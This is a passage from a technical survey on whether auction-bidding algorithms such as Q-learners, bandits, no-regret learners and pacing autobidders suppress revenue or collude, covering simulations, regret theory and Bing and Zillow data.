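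The two versions of the paper also draw different conclusions. In the preprint, Bichler and colleagues argue that coordination is unlikely to arise in a changing market if it doesn't arise in a stable one. In the journal version, they claim only that low first-price revenue can have a cause other than algorithmic collusion, and they say their results do not show that such collusion is unlikely in real ad markets. The journal version's conclusion is safer because their simulations leave out budgets that run down over a campaign, shifting demand and the difficulty of estimating what an impression is worth.

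### When many conditions vary at once

Most of these tests change one or two features of the 2022 simulation. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied up to ten at a time, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the reserve price and the learning rate. Most features had two settings, such as two or four bidders. Rawat balanced the combinations to separate each feature's average effect from those of the others.

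The six experiments covered three families of software: Q-learning, contextual bandits and pacing. Contextual bandits use information about the current auction to predict the profit from each bid. The two tested were LinUCB, which favours bids whose profits are uncertain, and a form of Thompson sampling. Pacing software scales its bids to control spending.

| Bidding software | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference | Rise from two to four bidders, as share of mean revenue |
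|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant value | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% | 21% |
| Q-learning, changing values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% | 24% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% | 21% |
| Pacing, multiplicative updates | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% | 54% |
| Pacing, feedback controller | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% | 37% |

Revenue is per auction in the table's first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two. The table gives the whole change from two bidders to four. Rawat's overview puts the effect of the number of bidders at roughly 11% to 29% of mean revenue, but those figures are regression coefficients, which measure half of that change.

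The number of bidders affected revenue more than any other feature in the first four experiments. Rawat concludes that sellers gain more from attracting bidders than from changing the format. This advice is sensible, but much of the effect is unrelated to coordination. If values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, competitive revenue rises from 0.33 with two bidders to 0.60 with four. Competitive revenue stays nearly the same only in the experiment with constant values, so that experiment's 21% figure is the best evidence that more bidders reduce bid suppression.

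### Why Rawat's Q-learners bid higher

In Rawat's first experiment the two formats earned almost the same revenue, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz had found revenue of 0.24 in first-price auctions and 0.95 in second-price auctions. One reason is that Rawat's figures average over very different conditions. In half the runs the bidders ignored future profits, in half they updated every bid after each auction, in half there were four bidders, and in half there was a reserve (minimum) price of 0.5. Only one run in sixteen combined two bidders who valued future profits, one-bid-at-a-time updating and no reserve, as in the main 2022 simulations.

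Rawat's programs also explored far more. Those that explored by picking random bids did so in every auction at first, then tapered off over the first 90,000 auctions. On the slower of two schedules, each program made about 45,000 random bids, compared with about 125 in the 2022 simulations. This extra exploration may also explain why the starting estimates hardly affected revenue in Rawat's simulations but were decisive for Bichler and colleagues, since thousands of trials of each bid would erase most of what a program started with.

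The more detailed results only partly match the 2022 findings. As expected, first-price auctions earned less relative to second-price auctions when bidders were patient, and when they updated only the bid they had just made. But Rawat's coefficients imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.06 more than second-price auctions with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found the strongest suppression with two bidders. Updating every bid at once, their remedy for low first-price bids, was also associated with lower average revenue in Rawat's first-price auctions. Rawat does not try to explain how the programs arrived at their bids, so these conflicts remain unresolved.

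The two studies of changing values also disagree. In Bichler and colleagues' study, Thompson sampling bidders earned the seller equal revenue in both formats, but in Rawat's they earned it 8.7% less in first-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues ran 100 times as many auctions and gave each value its own learner. Rawat's bidders learned from one auction to the next across all values, and in some runs each bidder's value depended partly on its rivals' information. Slower learning could explain Rawat's lower first-price revenue, but neither study tests this.

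### Why the ranking reverses under pacing

First-price auctions earned more when bidders used pacing software. The software's feedback controller raises bids whenever it has spent less than planned, in either auction format. With a large budget, it bids near or above full value even in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its whole bid. It spends roughly the same amount in either format when the budget is small. Rawat's results fit this pattern, since most of the first-price advantage appeared when budgets were large.

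Budgets also had the largest effect on revenue in both pacing experiments. Quadrupling them raised revenue by 94% of its mean under multiplicative pacing and by 72% under the feedback controller. A platform could mistake low bids from advertisers with tight budgets for coordination. If it then moved to second-price auctions, a change the Q-learning results support, it could lose revenue.

### Search auctions with several slots

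*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulates six search auctions with two to five bidders, each of whom has a different value per click. Its Q-learners learned over 1.5 million auctions and, unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's, could see every bidder's previous bid.

A generalized second-price auction has many Nash equilibria, so the researchers had to choose one as a benchmark. They used the one with the lowest revenue among those in which no advertiser would prefer the slot above its own at the price that slot's occupant pays. This equilibrium produces the same payments as truthful bidding in a VCG auction. In their main example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The benchmark prices are 3.15, 2.30, 1.60 and 1 per click, for a total revenue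 of 96.

The Q-learners started in one of two ways. The less informed ones began with random estimates centred on the advertiser's own value. The better informed ones began with the profit each bid would earn against rivals bidding at random, which requires knowing the auction's rules. The table shows revenue as a percentage of the benchmark.

| Advertisers' values per click | Generalized second-price, less informed | Generalized second-price, better informed | VCG, less informed | VCG, better informed |
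|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 75 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 102 | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| 100, 90, 60, 30 | 103 | 95 | 89 | 94 |
| 15, 10, 5 | 89 | 87 | 88 | 86 |
| 16, 15, 14 | 122 | 92 | 87 | 94 |

When the bidding programs had better information, revenue fell below the benchmark in all six generalized second-price auctions. When they had less, revenue was above the benchmark in three. The seller profited from the advertisers' mistakes, as the last auction shows. The three advertisers in that auction have nearly equal values, and the less informed programs bid 11.7, 10.6 and 10.3 on average. They ranked the advertisers in the right order in only 40% of runs and never reached a Nash equilibrium. The better informed programs bid 8.7, 8.2 and 7.9 and got the order right every time.

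More experience had a similar effect. When the algorithms started with less information, average revenue after 15 million auctions was below the benchmark in all six cases. Decarolis and colleagues also trained neural networks by showing them which bids would have earned the most against their rivals' last bids. With these networks, revenue was below the benchmark in four auctions and slightly above it in the two smallest.

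More information had the opposite effect in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, where each program could learn from it that raising a low bid would be profitable. In a generalized second-price auction, many low bids are already best replies, so a bidder would not gain by raising them. In the first five auctions, every run with the better informed start ended in a Nash equilibrium. Those bidders did not need threats to keep prices low, even though their memory would have allowed them to react to one another.

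The two-bidder auction also shows that second-price auctions do not always prevent low bids. It has only one slot, so it is an ordinary second-price auction under either rule. The advertiser with a value of 1 bid only about 0.65, and its rival paid 0.65 instead of 1. Bidding low did not reduce the loser's payoff because it would have lost anyway. In the 2022 simulations, both bidders had the same value, so either could gain by raising a low bid.

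Information also affects how the advertisers share the gains. In the five-bidder auction, the highest-value advertiser's average profit score was 35.65 when it alone had the better-informed start, and between 28.37 and 33.45 when one of the others had it. Adding a bidder that bid at random led to the right order in every run, with either kind of software. Revenue also rose, but an extra bidder tends to raise revenue anyway.

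### What happened when ad exchanges changed format

Display advertising became a natural place to look for these effects when exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions. Google's exchange, which Bichler and colleagues say controls about half of the world market, switched in 2019. Some exchanges still use the second-price rule.

One motive for the change was header bidding, in which a publisher collects first-price bids from several intermediaries before the main exchange runs its auction. While the exchange used the second-price rule, advertisers had to bid under two sets of rules for the same impression. Publishers also used the earlier bids to set price floors in later auctions. A single first-price rule removed some of this complexity.

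Bichler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer as evidence that bids fell after the switch. They also say that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses, and cite press coverage of a $5 million loss at PubMatic, one of the larger exchanges. In all of these accounts, bidders took time to adapt. An advertiser that lowers its bids before its rivals loses many more auctions, so it has a reason to lower them slowly.

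Ordinary competition predicts that bids will fall after a switch from second-price to first-price auctions, since profit maximisers bid below value only under the first-price rule. Slow adjustment can also create a misleading fall in revenue. Suppose A values an impression at $10 and B values it at $6. A pays $6 in the second-price auction. If A keeps bidding $10 after the switch, it pays $10, and once it learns to bid just above $6, the seller's revenue drops by almost 40%. Measurements that begin on the day of the switch would show a large decline, although the seller ends up earning about what it did in the second-price auction.

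Citing a 2021 study by Goke and co-authors, Bichler and colleagues warn that many other influences make the effect of the new format hard to isolate. Advertising budgets move with the economy, and prices vary with the season, the day of the week, the publisher and the type of impression. Exchanges also switched at different times, so researchers can compare them, but advertisers may have responded by moving their spending between exchanges, which would distort the comparison. A large exchange told Bichler and colleagues privately that it had trouble measuring the effect on its own revenue.

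Even accurate data on bids and revenue don't include what each impression was worth to the advertisers. With two bidders, values spread evenly up to $10 and a reserve of 50 cents, a bid of $2.12 could come from a profit maximiser if the impression is worth about $4.20, from software that maximises return on investment if it is worth $8, or from one of two coordinating programs if it is worth $9 to each. Economists can estimate values from bids, but the usual method assumes that bidders are playing a competitive equilibrium, so using those estimates to test for coordination would be circular.

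## What regret-minimising bidders can and cannot sustain

Each simulation tests one algorithm with one group of settings. Theorists have tried to cover many algorithms at once by starting from a property the algorithms share. Over a long series of auctions, the bidder does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed bid. This property alone doesn't rule out low bids in a first-price auction, and whether they occur depends heavily on how the software uses its past results.

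### Two kinds of regret

Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned by bidding differently, assuming its rivals' bids had stayed the same. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, sets out two versions. Write b_t for the bid made in auction t and u_t(b) for the profit that a bid of b would have earned there. After T auctions, external regret is

max over b of (1/T) · Σ [u_t(b) − u_t(b_t)],

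the average gain from making one fixed bid every time. Swap regret, also called internal regret, is

max over f of (1/T) · Σ [u_t(f(b_t)) − u_t(b_t)],

where f is a rule that replaces each bid with another, such as "bid $3 whenever you bid $2".

Suppose an advertiser in a series of first-price auctions values each impression at $10. In half of the auctions it bids $2 and its rival bids $3. In the other half it bids $6 and its rival bids $5. It earns $2 an auction on average. A fixed bid of $5.01 would have won every auction and earned $4.99 each time, so its external regret is about $3 an auction. Replacing each $2 bid with $3.01 and each $6 bid with $5.01 would have earned $5.99 on average, so its swap regret is about $4 an auction. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the replacement rule may replace every bid with the same one.

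A regret-minimising algorithm is one whose external regret per auction shrinks towards zero, whatever its rivals bid. The standard example is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. The program gives each possible bid a weight, starting at 1, and makes each bid with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each auction it updates all the weights:

new w(b) = old w(b) · exp(η · u(b)).

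The learning rate η is a small positive number. If η = 0.1, a bid that would have earned 0.50 gains about 5% in weight, and a bid that would have lost keeps its weight.

With k possible bids, profits between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, expected regret per auction over T auctions is at most 2h·√(ln k / T). For 100 possible bids, profits of up to $1 and a million auctions, this bound is less than half a cent. Exp3, the algorithm that did well in Bichler and colleagues' simulations, adapts the rule to bidders who see only the result of their own bid. Its bound in the same case is about 5.6 cents, because these bidders get less information from each auction.

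### Low bids that leave no regret

If every bidder has vanishing external regret, the record of their bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws one auction at random from the record and privately tells each bidder what it bid there. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no bidder would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always make the same bid. It is a correlated equilibrium, a stricter condition, if no bidder would gain by changing its bid after hearing from the mediator. The record approaches a correlated equilibrium if every bidder has vanishing swap regret. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions.

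Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example of how low bids can be in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Two bidders each value an impression at 1 and compete in first-price auctions, with ties settled at random. They spread their play evenly over four pairs of bids: (0, 0), (0.46, 0.46), (0.64, 0.64) and (0.73, 0.73). Each wins half the time, so its average profit is

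¼ · ½ · (1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27) ≈ 0.271.

The best fixed bids are those just above one of the rival's four bids. If bids are in whole cents, they earn the following:

| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Profit per win | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.99 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.260 |

Even with finer bids, no fixed bid earns more than 0.27, so neither bidder has any external regret. The seller gets 0.46 on average, although competitive bidding would bring it nearly 1. A fixed bid does poorly because raising it to win more often also means paying more when the rival bids nothing.

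A bidder's swap regret, by contrast, is about 0.26, because adding one cent to each of its four bids would let it win every auction and earn about 0.53, nearly twice as much.

Revenue can fall further if the matched bids vary continuously. Suppose both bidders always make the same bid, and the chance that it is at or below x is 1/(e·(1 − x)), for x between 0 and about 0.63. A bidder who switched to any fixed bid in that range would earn 1/e, or about 0.37, the same as by following the pattern. The seller gets 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, which is the lowest revenue in any coarse correlated equilibrium of this auction.

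To reach such an outcome, software has to play the right bids in the right order. Kolumbus and Nisan describe agents that follow a schedule fixed in advance and, if the other agent departs from it, switch permanently to an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm. These agents have low regret against any rival, so low regret alone does not rule out low bids. But someone would have to give both agents the same schedule, which looks much more like an agreement than independent learning.

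### Bidders that go by average results

Multiplicative weights would not stay on the four-pair schedule because it is a mean-based learner, which means it rarely makes a bid whose average past profit is clearly below another's. Formally, if one bid's total past profit is more than γT below another's, the algorithm makes the worse bid with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of auctions T grows. Exp3 is also mean-based.

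On the schedule, a bid of 0 earns 0.50 whenever a bidder makes it, because the rival is also bidding 0 at that moment. But averaged over all the rival's bids, it would have earned only 0.125, compared with 0.265 for a bid of 0.47. A mean-based learner chooses bids using only these averages, so it stops bidding 0. The other three scheduled bids also earn less on average than a bid of 0.47.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders in a first-price auction converge to a stable long-run pattern, the price ends up within a few bid steps of the lower of their two values. The bidder with the higher value almost always wins if the steps are small compared with the difference between the values. This is the outcome of a second-price auction with truthful bids.

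The proof eliminates bids one at a time, starting with the lowest still in use. Suppose two programs with a value of 1 both have 0.30 as their lowest bid. A bid of 0.30 can win only by a coin toss, when the other program also bids 0.30. A bid of 0.31 would win all of those auctions and do at least as well against higher bids, so its average profit moves ahead and both programs drop 0.30. The same argument then applies to 0.31, and so on up. If one program's lowest bid is below every bid the other makes, that bid never wins, and its average profit of zero falls behind that of higher bids.

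The theorem assumes convergence, but Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that its result holds for multiplicative weights without that assumption. In their simulations, the price reached the predicted level both when the bidders' values were 1 and 0.5 and when both values were 1. Convergence in the second case was very slow, so a seller could lose revenue for a long time before bids became competitive. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret lead to the same price even if they are not mean-based, because every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction gives that price.

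The result helps explain why Exp3 bidders reached the equilibrium in Bichler and colleagues' simulations while some Q-learners did not. But because a mean-based bidder relies on averages, its old results lose their influence slowly, and a seller that knows the bidder is mean-based can exploit this.

### Why the loser in a second-price auction stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in a second-price auction, two multiplicative-weights bidders with different values end up at a price below the lower value, even though truthful bidding is a best reply whatever the rival does. In their simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.50 under truthful bidding.

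At first, both programs bid more or less at random. The program with the value of 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5, which wins every time because the agents in this model never bid more than their values. From then on, every bid its rival can make loses and earns nothing, so the update multiplies each of the rival's weights by exp(0), which is 1, and the weights stop changing. The rival's bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones because they won a few early auctions. An even spread would give an average price of 0.25, and the extra weight on higher bids raises it to 0.27.

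Neither bidder has any regret. The loser could not have won at a profit, and the winner pays the same whatever it bids above 0.5. The bids are suppressed, but this hardly counts as coordination, because the loser is not bidding low in exchange for anything. The losing Q-learner in Decarolis and colleagues' two-bidder auction also bid below its value.

One change to the model that raises the price is a long opening phase of random bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work by Feng and co-authors, in which such a phase leads both programs to bid truthfully because the weaker bidder wins often enough during it to learn that its full value is its best bid.

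Changing values have a similar effect, because a bidder that loses to one rival may face a weaker one in the next auction. In *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) drew each bidder's value at random from 21 levels between 0 and 1 in every auction. Two multiplicative-weights bidders produced revenue of 0.326 in second-price auctions and 0.320 in first-price auctions, compared with the 0.325 that truthful bidding would bring with the same values. With ten bidders, revenue was 0.833 and 0.831 respectively, close to the theoretical value of about 0.82.

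Chen and colleagues also tested EXP3-IX, a variant of Exp3. With ten bidders, it produced about 0.78 in first-price auctions and 0.77 in second-price auctions after a million rounds. The shortfall from the benchmark is more likely due to incomplete learning than to coordination, because it is about the same in both formats and was small with two bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss to be smaller in real markets than in their simulations, but they are not convinced that it is small.

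### Misreporting a value to one's own agent

The low price in second-price auctions gives advertisers a reason to enter false values into their own bidding software. Suppose one advertiser values an impression at 0.4 and the other at 0.5, and each enters a value into a multiplicative-weights agent. If both enter their true values, the first advertiser's agent always loses in the long run. If the first advertiser instead enters a value of 1, its agent learns to bid above 0.5, wins every auction and pays about 0.27. The advertiser gains about 0.13 per auction, and the impression goes to the advertiser who values it less.

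Reporting an even higher value helps the user a little more. The exaggerating agent then makes almost no bids below 0.5 at the start, so the rival agent wins hardly any early auctions and keeps its bids closer to an even spread. Kolumbus and Nisan treat the choice of what to report as a game between the users. The game has many equilibria, in which one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports anything below a certain limit. The seller's revenue is close to half of the lower report, which differs between equilibria, so the theory gives no single prediction for revenue.

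Users do not gain by misreporting their values to mean-based agents in first-price auctions, provided the agents converge. The agent with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly the other's reported value, as in a second-price auction with agents that bid the values reported to them. The usual argument for reporting one's true value therefore applies.

This is no longer true when a first-price auction sells two slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the top slot brings one click and the bottom slot half a click on average. Each winner pays its own bid per click, and both advertisers value a click at 1, so the clicks are worth 1.5 in total. In the Nash equilibrium, each advertiser earns 0.5 and the seller gets the remaining 0.5.

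Two multiplicative-weights agents with truthful users cycle instead of playing this equilibrium. They outbid each other by small amounts until the price nears 0.5. Above that price, the bottom slot is the better deal because it costs almost nothing, so bids drop to zero and start rising again. Each user earns about 0.52, and the seller's share falls from 33% to 31%.

Most of the seller's loss comes from misreporting. In equilibrium, one user reports a very high value and the other reports about 0.54. The second user's agent then mostly bids zero and gets the bottom slot, worth 0.5 to its user, for free. The first user's agent gets the top slot at an average price of 1/6, and its user earns 5/6. Together the users keep 89% of the total value, and the seller gets 11%.

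Reaching this equilibrium takes some luck or an understanding between the users, since each would prefer to be the one who reports the high value. If both report it, their agents bid the price up and both users lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan have not fully proved how the agents bid in the two-slot auction. They use a formula for the long-run pattern that closely matches their simulations.

### Agents that avoid dominated choices

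Many sensible learning algorithms are not mean-based. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, propose a broader condition. They call an action δ-dominated if a single alternative action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of past rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if it almost never takes such actions in the long run. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that δ-dominated actions eventually make up at most a fraction ε of the agent's play.

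Domination avoidance allows a wider range of behaviour than mean-based learning does. If an action earns slightly more than the alternative in 60% of rounds and far less in the other 40%, a mean-based learner drops it. A domination-avoiding agent may keep it, because the action earns less in only 40% of rounds, not in nearly all of them.

Nisan and Zerah apply the condition to two sellers who repeatedly choose prices. Suppose a price of $10 earns less than $9 whatever the rival charges. Both agents eventually stop using $10. Then $9 may earn less than $8 against every price still in use, in which case the agents drop $9 too. Game theorists call this process the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Nisan and Zerah prove that, in any game with a finite number of actions, domination-avoiding agents almost never play an action that this process eliminates.

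In the pricing model that Calvano and co-authors used, the cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. With two identical sellers, eliminating dominated prices rules out every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one, so domination-avoiding sellers cannot keep prices high. Low external regret does not rule out high prices. In a version of the model where customers always buy from one of the two sellers, Nisan and Zerah construct regret-minimising agents that sustain arbitrarily high prices.

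All mean-based learners are domination-avoiding. So is multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time, which is not mean-based because early results count for more than later ones. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret also qualify, although none of them is mean-based. An agent that remembers its rivals' last moves qualifies too, as long as it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a finite number of situations.

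Memory therefore does not explain why Calvano's Q-learners fall outside the class of domination-avoiding agents. Nisan and Zerah attribute the difference to foresight. A Q-learner also counts future payoffs, so it can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and avoid the cut even if cutting always raises its immediate profit. A domination-avoiding agent cannot give up a gain available in nearly every round for the sake of later profits.

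This explanation does not fit Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, which had no memory and repeated dominated bids because their estimates were out of date. The experiments by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cast doubt on it even for Calvano's programs. Foresight is enough to take an algorithm outside the class, but it isn't necessary.

### What carries over from pricing to auctions

The elimination argument requires one action to be strictly better than another in every case, but in auctions all losing bids earn zero. In the first-price auction with two bidders who each have a value of 1 and bids from 0.05 to 0.95, bids of 0.30 and 0.35 both earn nothing if the rival bids 0.90, so 0.35 does not strictly dominate 0.30. Only a bid of 0.95 earns something against every rival bid, but it earns at most 0.05, and every lower bid earns more than that when the rival bids 0.05. Elimination therefore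 removes no bids, and the theorem does not narrow down the outcome.

The four-pair schedule shows that the gap exists. Each of its bids does at least as well as any given alternative in at least a quarter of the auctions, so none is δ-dominated for a small δ. An agent could follow the schedule and, if its rival deviated, switch permanently to multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate. That agent would be domination-avoiding and have no external regret, but two such agents would leave the seller with only 0.46. In first-price auctions, protection against low bids comes from the narrower properties of being mean-based or having vanishing swap regret.

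In a second-price auction with the same grid and two bidders who both have a value of 1, a bid of 0.05 can at best tie, and 0.95 earns strictly more against every possible rival bid. Once 0.05 is eliminated, the same is true of 0.10, and elimination continues until only 0.95 is left. This result depends on the grid excluding 1.00. If the bidders could also bid 1.00, a rival making that bid would leave every bid with zero profit, so no bid would be strictly dominated. When the values differ, the multiplicative-weights bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation are domination-avoiding, but the winner still pays 0.27 instead of 0.50.

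### Whether real advertisers have low regret

Measuring a real bidder's regret requires knowing the bidder's value, which is private. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimated the two together without assuming that bidders are in equilibrium. They calculated how much regret the bidder's bids would imply for each possible value, and chose the value that made regret smallest relative to profit.

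Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $200. A higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks for another $80, or $4 each. An advertiser without regret must therefore value a click at no more than $4. If a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $60, or $3 each, the value must be at least $3, so any value between $3 and $4 fits the bids. If the lower bid would have saved $100 instead, the value would have to be at least $5, and no value fits. The closest fit is $4.50, at which either change would have earned the advertiser $10 more.

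Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine over one week. All nine changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, which suggests that software was setting them. In each account, about 30% of the listings (combinations of a keyword and an ad) had almost no regret. For the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The researchers interpret the second group as bidders still learning.

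This supports the theory less than it may seem to. The method uses the value that gives the bidder the lowest regret, so true regret could be higher, and even these lowest estimates were substantial for most listings. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values, which is not evidence of coordination in a generalized second-price auction. Low external regret would not have ruled out coordination either, because bidders on the four-pair schedule have no external regret.

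People who bid by hand fit the theory less well. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) studies estate agents who bid for ad space on the property website Zillow, which offered them a recommended bid. About half of those who chose their own bids would have had less regret if they had followed the recommendation. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment by Nisan and Noti, in which participants with high values had very low regret, while those whose values were too low to win sometimes bid irrationally.

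Predicting bids is a stricter test of the theory. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders. They estimated each bidder's value and how fast it reacted, then forecast its hourly bids. One of their models was online gradient descent, a regret-minimising rule that moves the bid a small step in whichever direction would have raised the last hour's profit. Its average error was 12.0%, compared with 27.4% for a model in which bidders always made the best reply to the last hour and 10.4% for a standard machine-learning method that used only past bids.

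The learning model did better when conditions changed. Noti and Syrgkanis selected days on which bids were clearly higher than at night and forecast those bids using only night-time data. Gradient descent had an average error of 16.5%, compared with 19.7% for the best-reply model and at least 19.1% for the methods that used only past bids.

Much of the improvement over the best-reply model may be due to bids changing slowly. In the first test, replying to the bidder's whole history instead of the last hour cut the error from 27.4% to 23.8%. Replying to the last hour but staying close to the previous bid cut the error to 11.8%. The data therefore support gradual adjustment more clearly than regret minimisation. Noti and Syrgkanis did not test whether the software was mean-based or had low swap regret.

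The forecasts also improved when the model assumed that bidders had a target for how visible their ads should be, as well as seeking profit from clicks. The median error fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, and forecasts were better for 68% of bidders. An advertiser that pays extra to be seen will appear to have regret if the analyst counts only profit from clicks, even when its software is bidding as instructed.

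## Bidders with budgets and return targets

Most advertisers give their bidding software a budget, a return-on-spend target or both, and ask it to get as much value as those limits allow. According to *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022), autobidders with return targets dominate the market in many regions. Such software can pay far less than an impression is worth even when no bidder is bidding low to keep prices down, and its bids can rise and fall repeatedly in a pattern that resembles price wars. The budgets and targets that advertisers choose to report can also lower prices.

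### One multiplier for every auction

A value-maximising autobidder has a budget B and must get at least τ in value, on average, for each dollar it spends. In a second-price auction, an impression of value v costs the highest rival bid, p, so the autobidder controls only which impressions it buys. It should start with those that offer the most value per dollar, v/p, and continue until it has spent B or its average value per dollar has fallen to τ.

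To find the cut-off, put a weight on each limit: β for the budget and κ for the return target. Each weight measures how much extra value a slightly looser limit would bring, and it is zero if the limit does not bind. An impression is worth winning if

v − β·p + κ·(v − τ·p) ≥ 0,

which is the same as p ≤ m·v, with m = (1 + κ)/(β + κ·τ). The autobidder wins exactly these impressions if it bids m·v in every auction. It therefore needs to find only one number, the multiplier m, and this is why pacing works.

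Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, note that applying a single multiplier to all values is optimal when each impression is a negligible part of the total, and close to optimal otherwise. In their example, a bidder with a return target of 1 wins two items by bidding its true values. The two items are worth 8 in total and cost 7. A third item is worth 7 and costs 8. If the bidder bids 7/6 of its values, it wins all three and pays 15 for a total value of 15, which still meets the target. A return target can therefore push bids above value, because the surplus from the first two items covers the overpayment for the third.

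In a first-price auction the bid also sets the price, and a single multiplier is not generally the best strategy. Bidders still use one, and Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that software outside the platform may have no alternative. The software submits one bid, which the platform multiplies by a click prediction that the software can't see.

The right multiplier depends on future auctions, so the software has to learn it. For an advertiser with a budget, Gaitonde and colleagues study a rule that bids v/(1 + μ) and then updates μ after each auction:

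new μ = old μ + ε · (z − ρ).

Here z is what the bidder has just spent, ρ is the budget divided by the number of auctions, and ε is a small step size. Spending more than ρ lowers the next bid and spending less raises it. The rule keeps μ at zero or above, so the software never bids more than the impression is worth.

### A low price without coordination

Two advertisers compete for 100 identical impressions in first-price auctions. Each values an impression at $1 and has a budget of $20, so ρ is $0.20. When both bid $0.40, each wins half of the auctions. In each auction, the winner spends $0.20 more than ρ and the loser spends $0.20 less, so each advertiser's changes in μ cancel out over time and the bids stay near $0.40. Each advertiser wins 50 impressions and spends its whole budget.

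A seller who saw only the bids might suspect coordination, because two identical advertisers are both bidding 40% of what an impression is worth, much like the Q-learners in the 2022 simulations. Those Q-learners could have earned more by bidding slightly higher, but if one of these advertisers bid $0.41, it would win every auction until its budget ran out after 48 impressions, two fewer than before.

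The price is $0.40 because the two budgets total $40 and there are 100 impressions to buy. Budgets of $30 each would raise it to $0.60, and budgets of $50 or more each would raise it to $1. If one advertiser had $30 and the other $10, the price would still be $0.40, but they would win 75 and 25 impressions. The seller collects both budgets in full, so no other auction format could collect more.

Economists call this outcome a first-price pacing equilibrium. Each bidder multiplies its values by a number between 0 and 1 to set its bids, the highest bid wins and sets the price, and any bidder with money left over bids its full value. Such an equilibrium always exists, and its prices are unique. In 2007, Borgs and co-authors showed that bidders reach it quickly if they follow a simple rule of lowering their bids after overspending and raising them after underspending. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract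 Mechanisms* (2026) extends this result to other auctions in which payments rise fast enough when all bids rise together.

### Bids that move in cycles

Second-price auctions are less stable. They can have several pacing equilibria, and finding even one is computationally hard when bidders have budgets, so there is little reason to expect simple software to find one in every market. A platform also can't easily steer its bidders towards a good outcome. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) shows that when bidders have return targets, even approximating the equilibrium with the highest revenue or total value is computationally hard.

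Paes Leme and colleagues modeled return-targeting software. Each autobidder has a return target of 1 and changes its multiplier at a rate equal to its surplus, which is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. The multiplier rises when the surplus is positive and falls when it is negative. As long as the multipliers stay within bounds, each bidder meets its target on average over a long campaign, even if its bids never settle.

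With two bidders, bids do settle, but not always at the same prices. In one example, the first bidder values two items at 2 and 1, and the second values them at 1 and 2. If both bid twice their values, each wins its favourite item and pays 2 for it, so the seller gets 4. But the slightest imbalance pushes them towards a different outcome. One bidder wins both items for 3, exactly what they are worth to it, while the other bids its true values and wins nothing. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, although neither bidder is bidding below value.

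Three bidders can cycle forever. Paes Leme and colleagues arranged them in a ring, with these average values in proportion:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each bidder usually wins the item it values at 2, at a price set by the bidder that values it at 1. When bidder 1 raises its multiplier, item 2 becomes more expensive, so bidder 2 misses its target and lowers its own multiplier. That makes item 3 cheaper for bidder 3, which then bids more and raises the price of item 1. Bidder 1 then has to lower its multiplier, and the same steps repeat with each increase and decrease reversed.

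In the simulations, a ring of five bidders also cycled, while a ring of four settled with alternating high and low multipliers. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the multipliers combined two rhythms and never repeated exactly. Each program reacts only to its own return and none is punishing a rival, but in bid records these waves could look like price wars followed by a return to cooperation.
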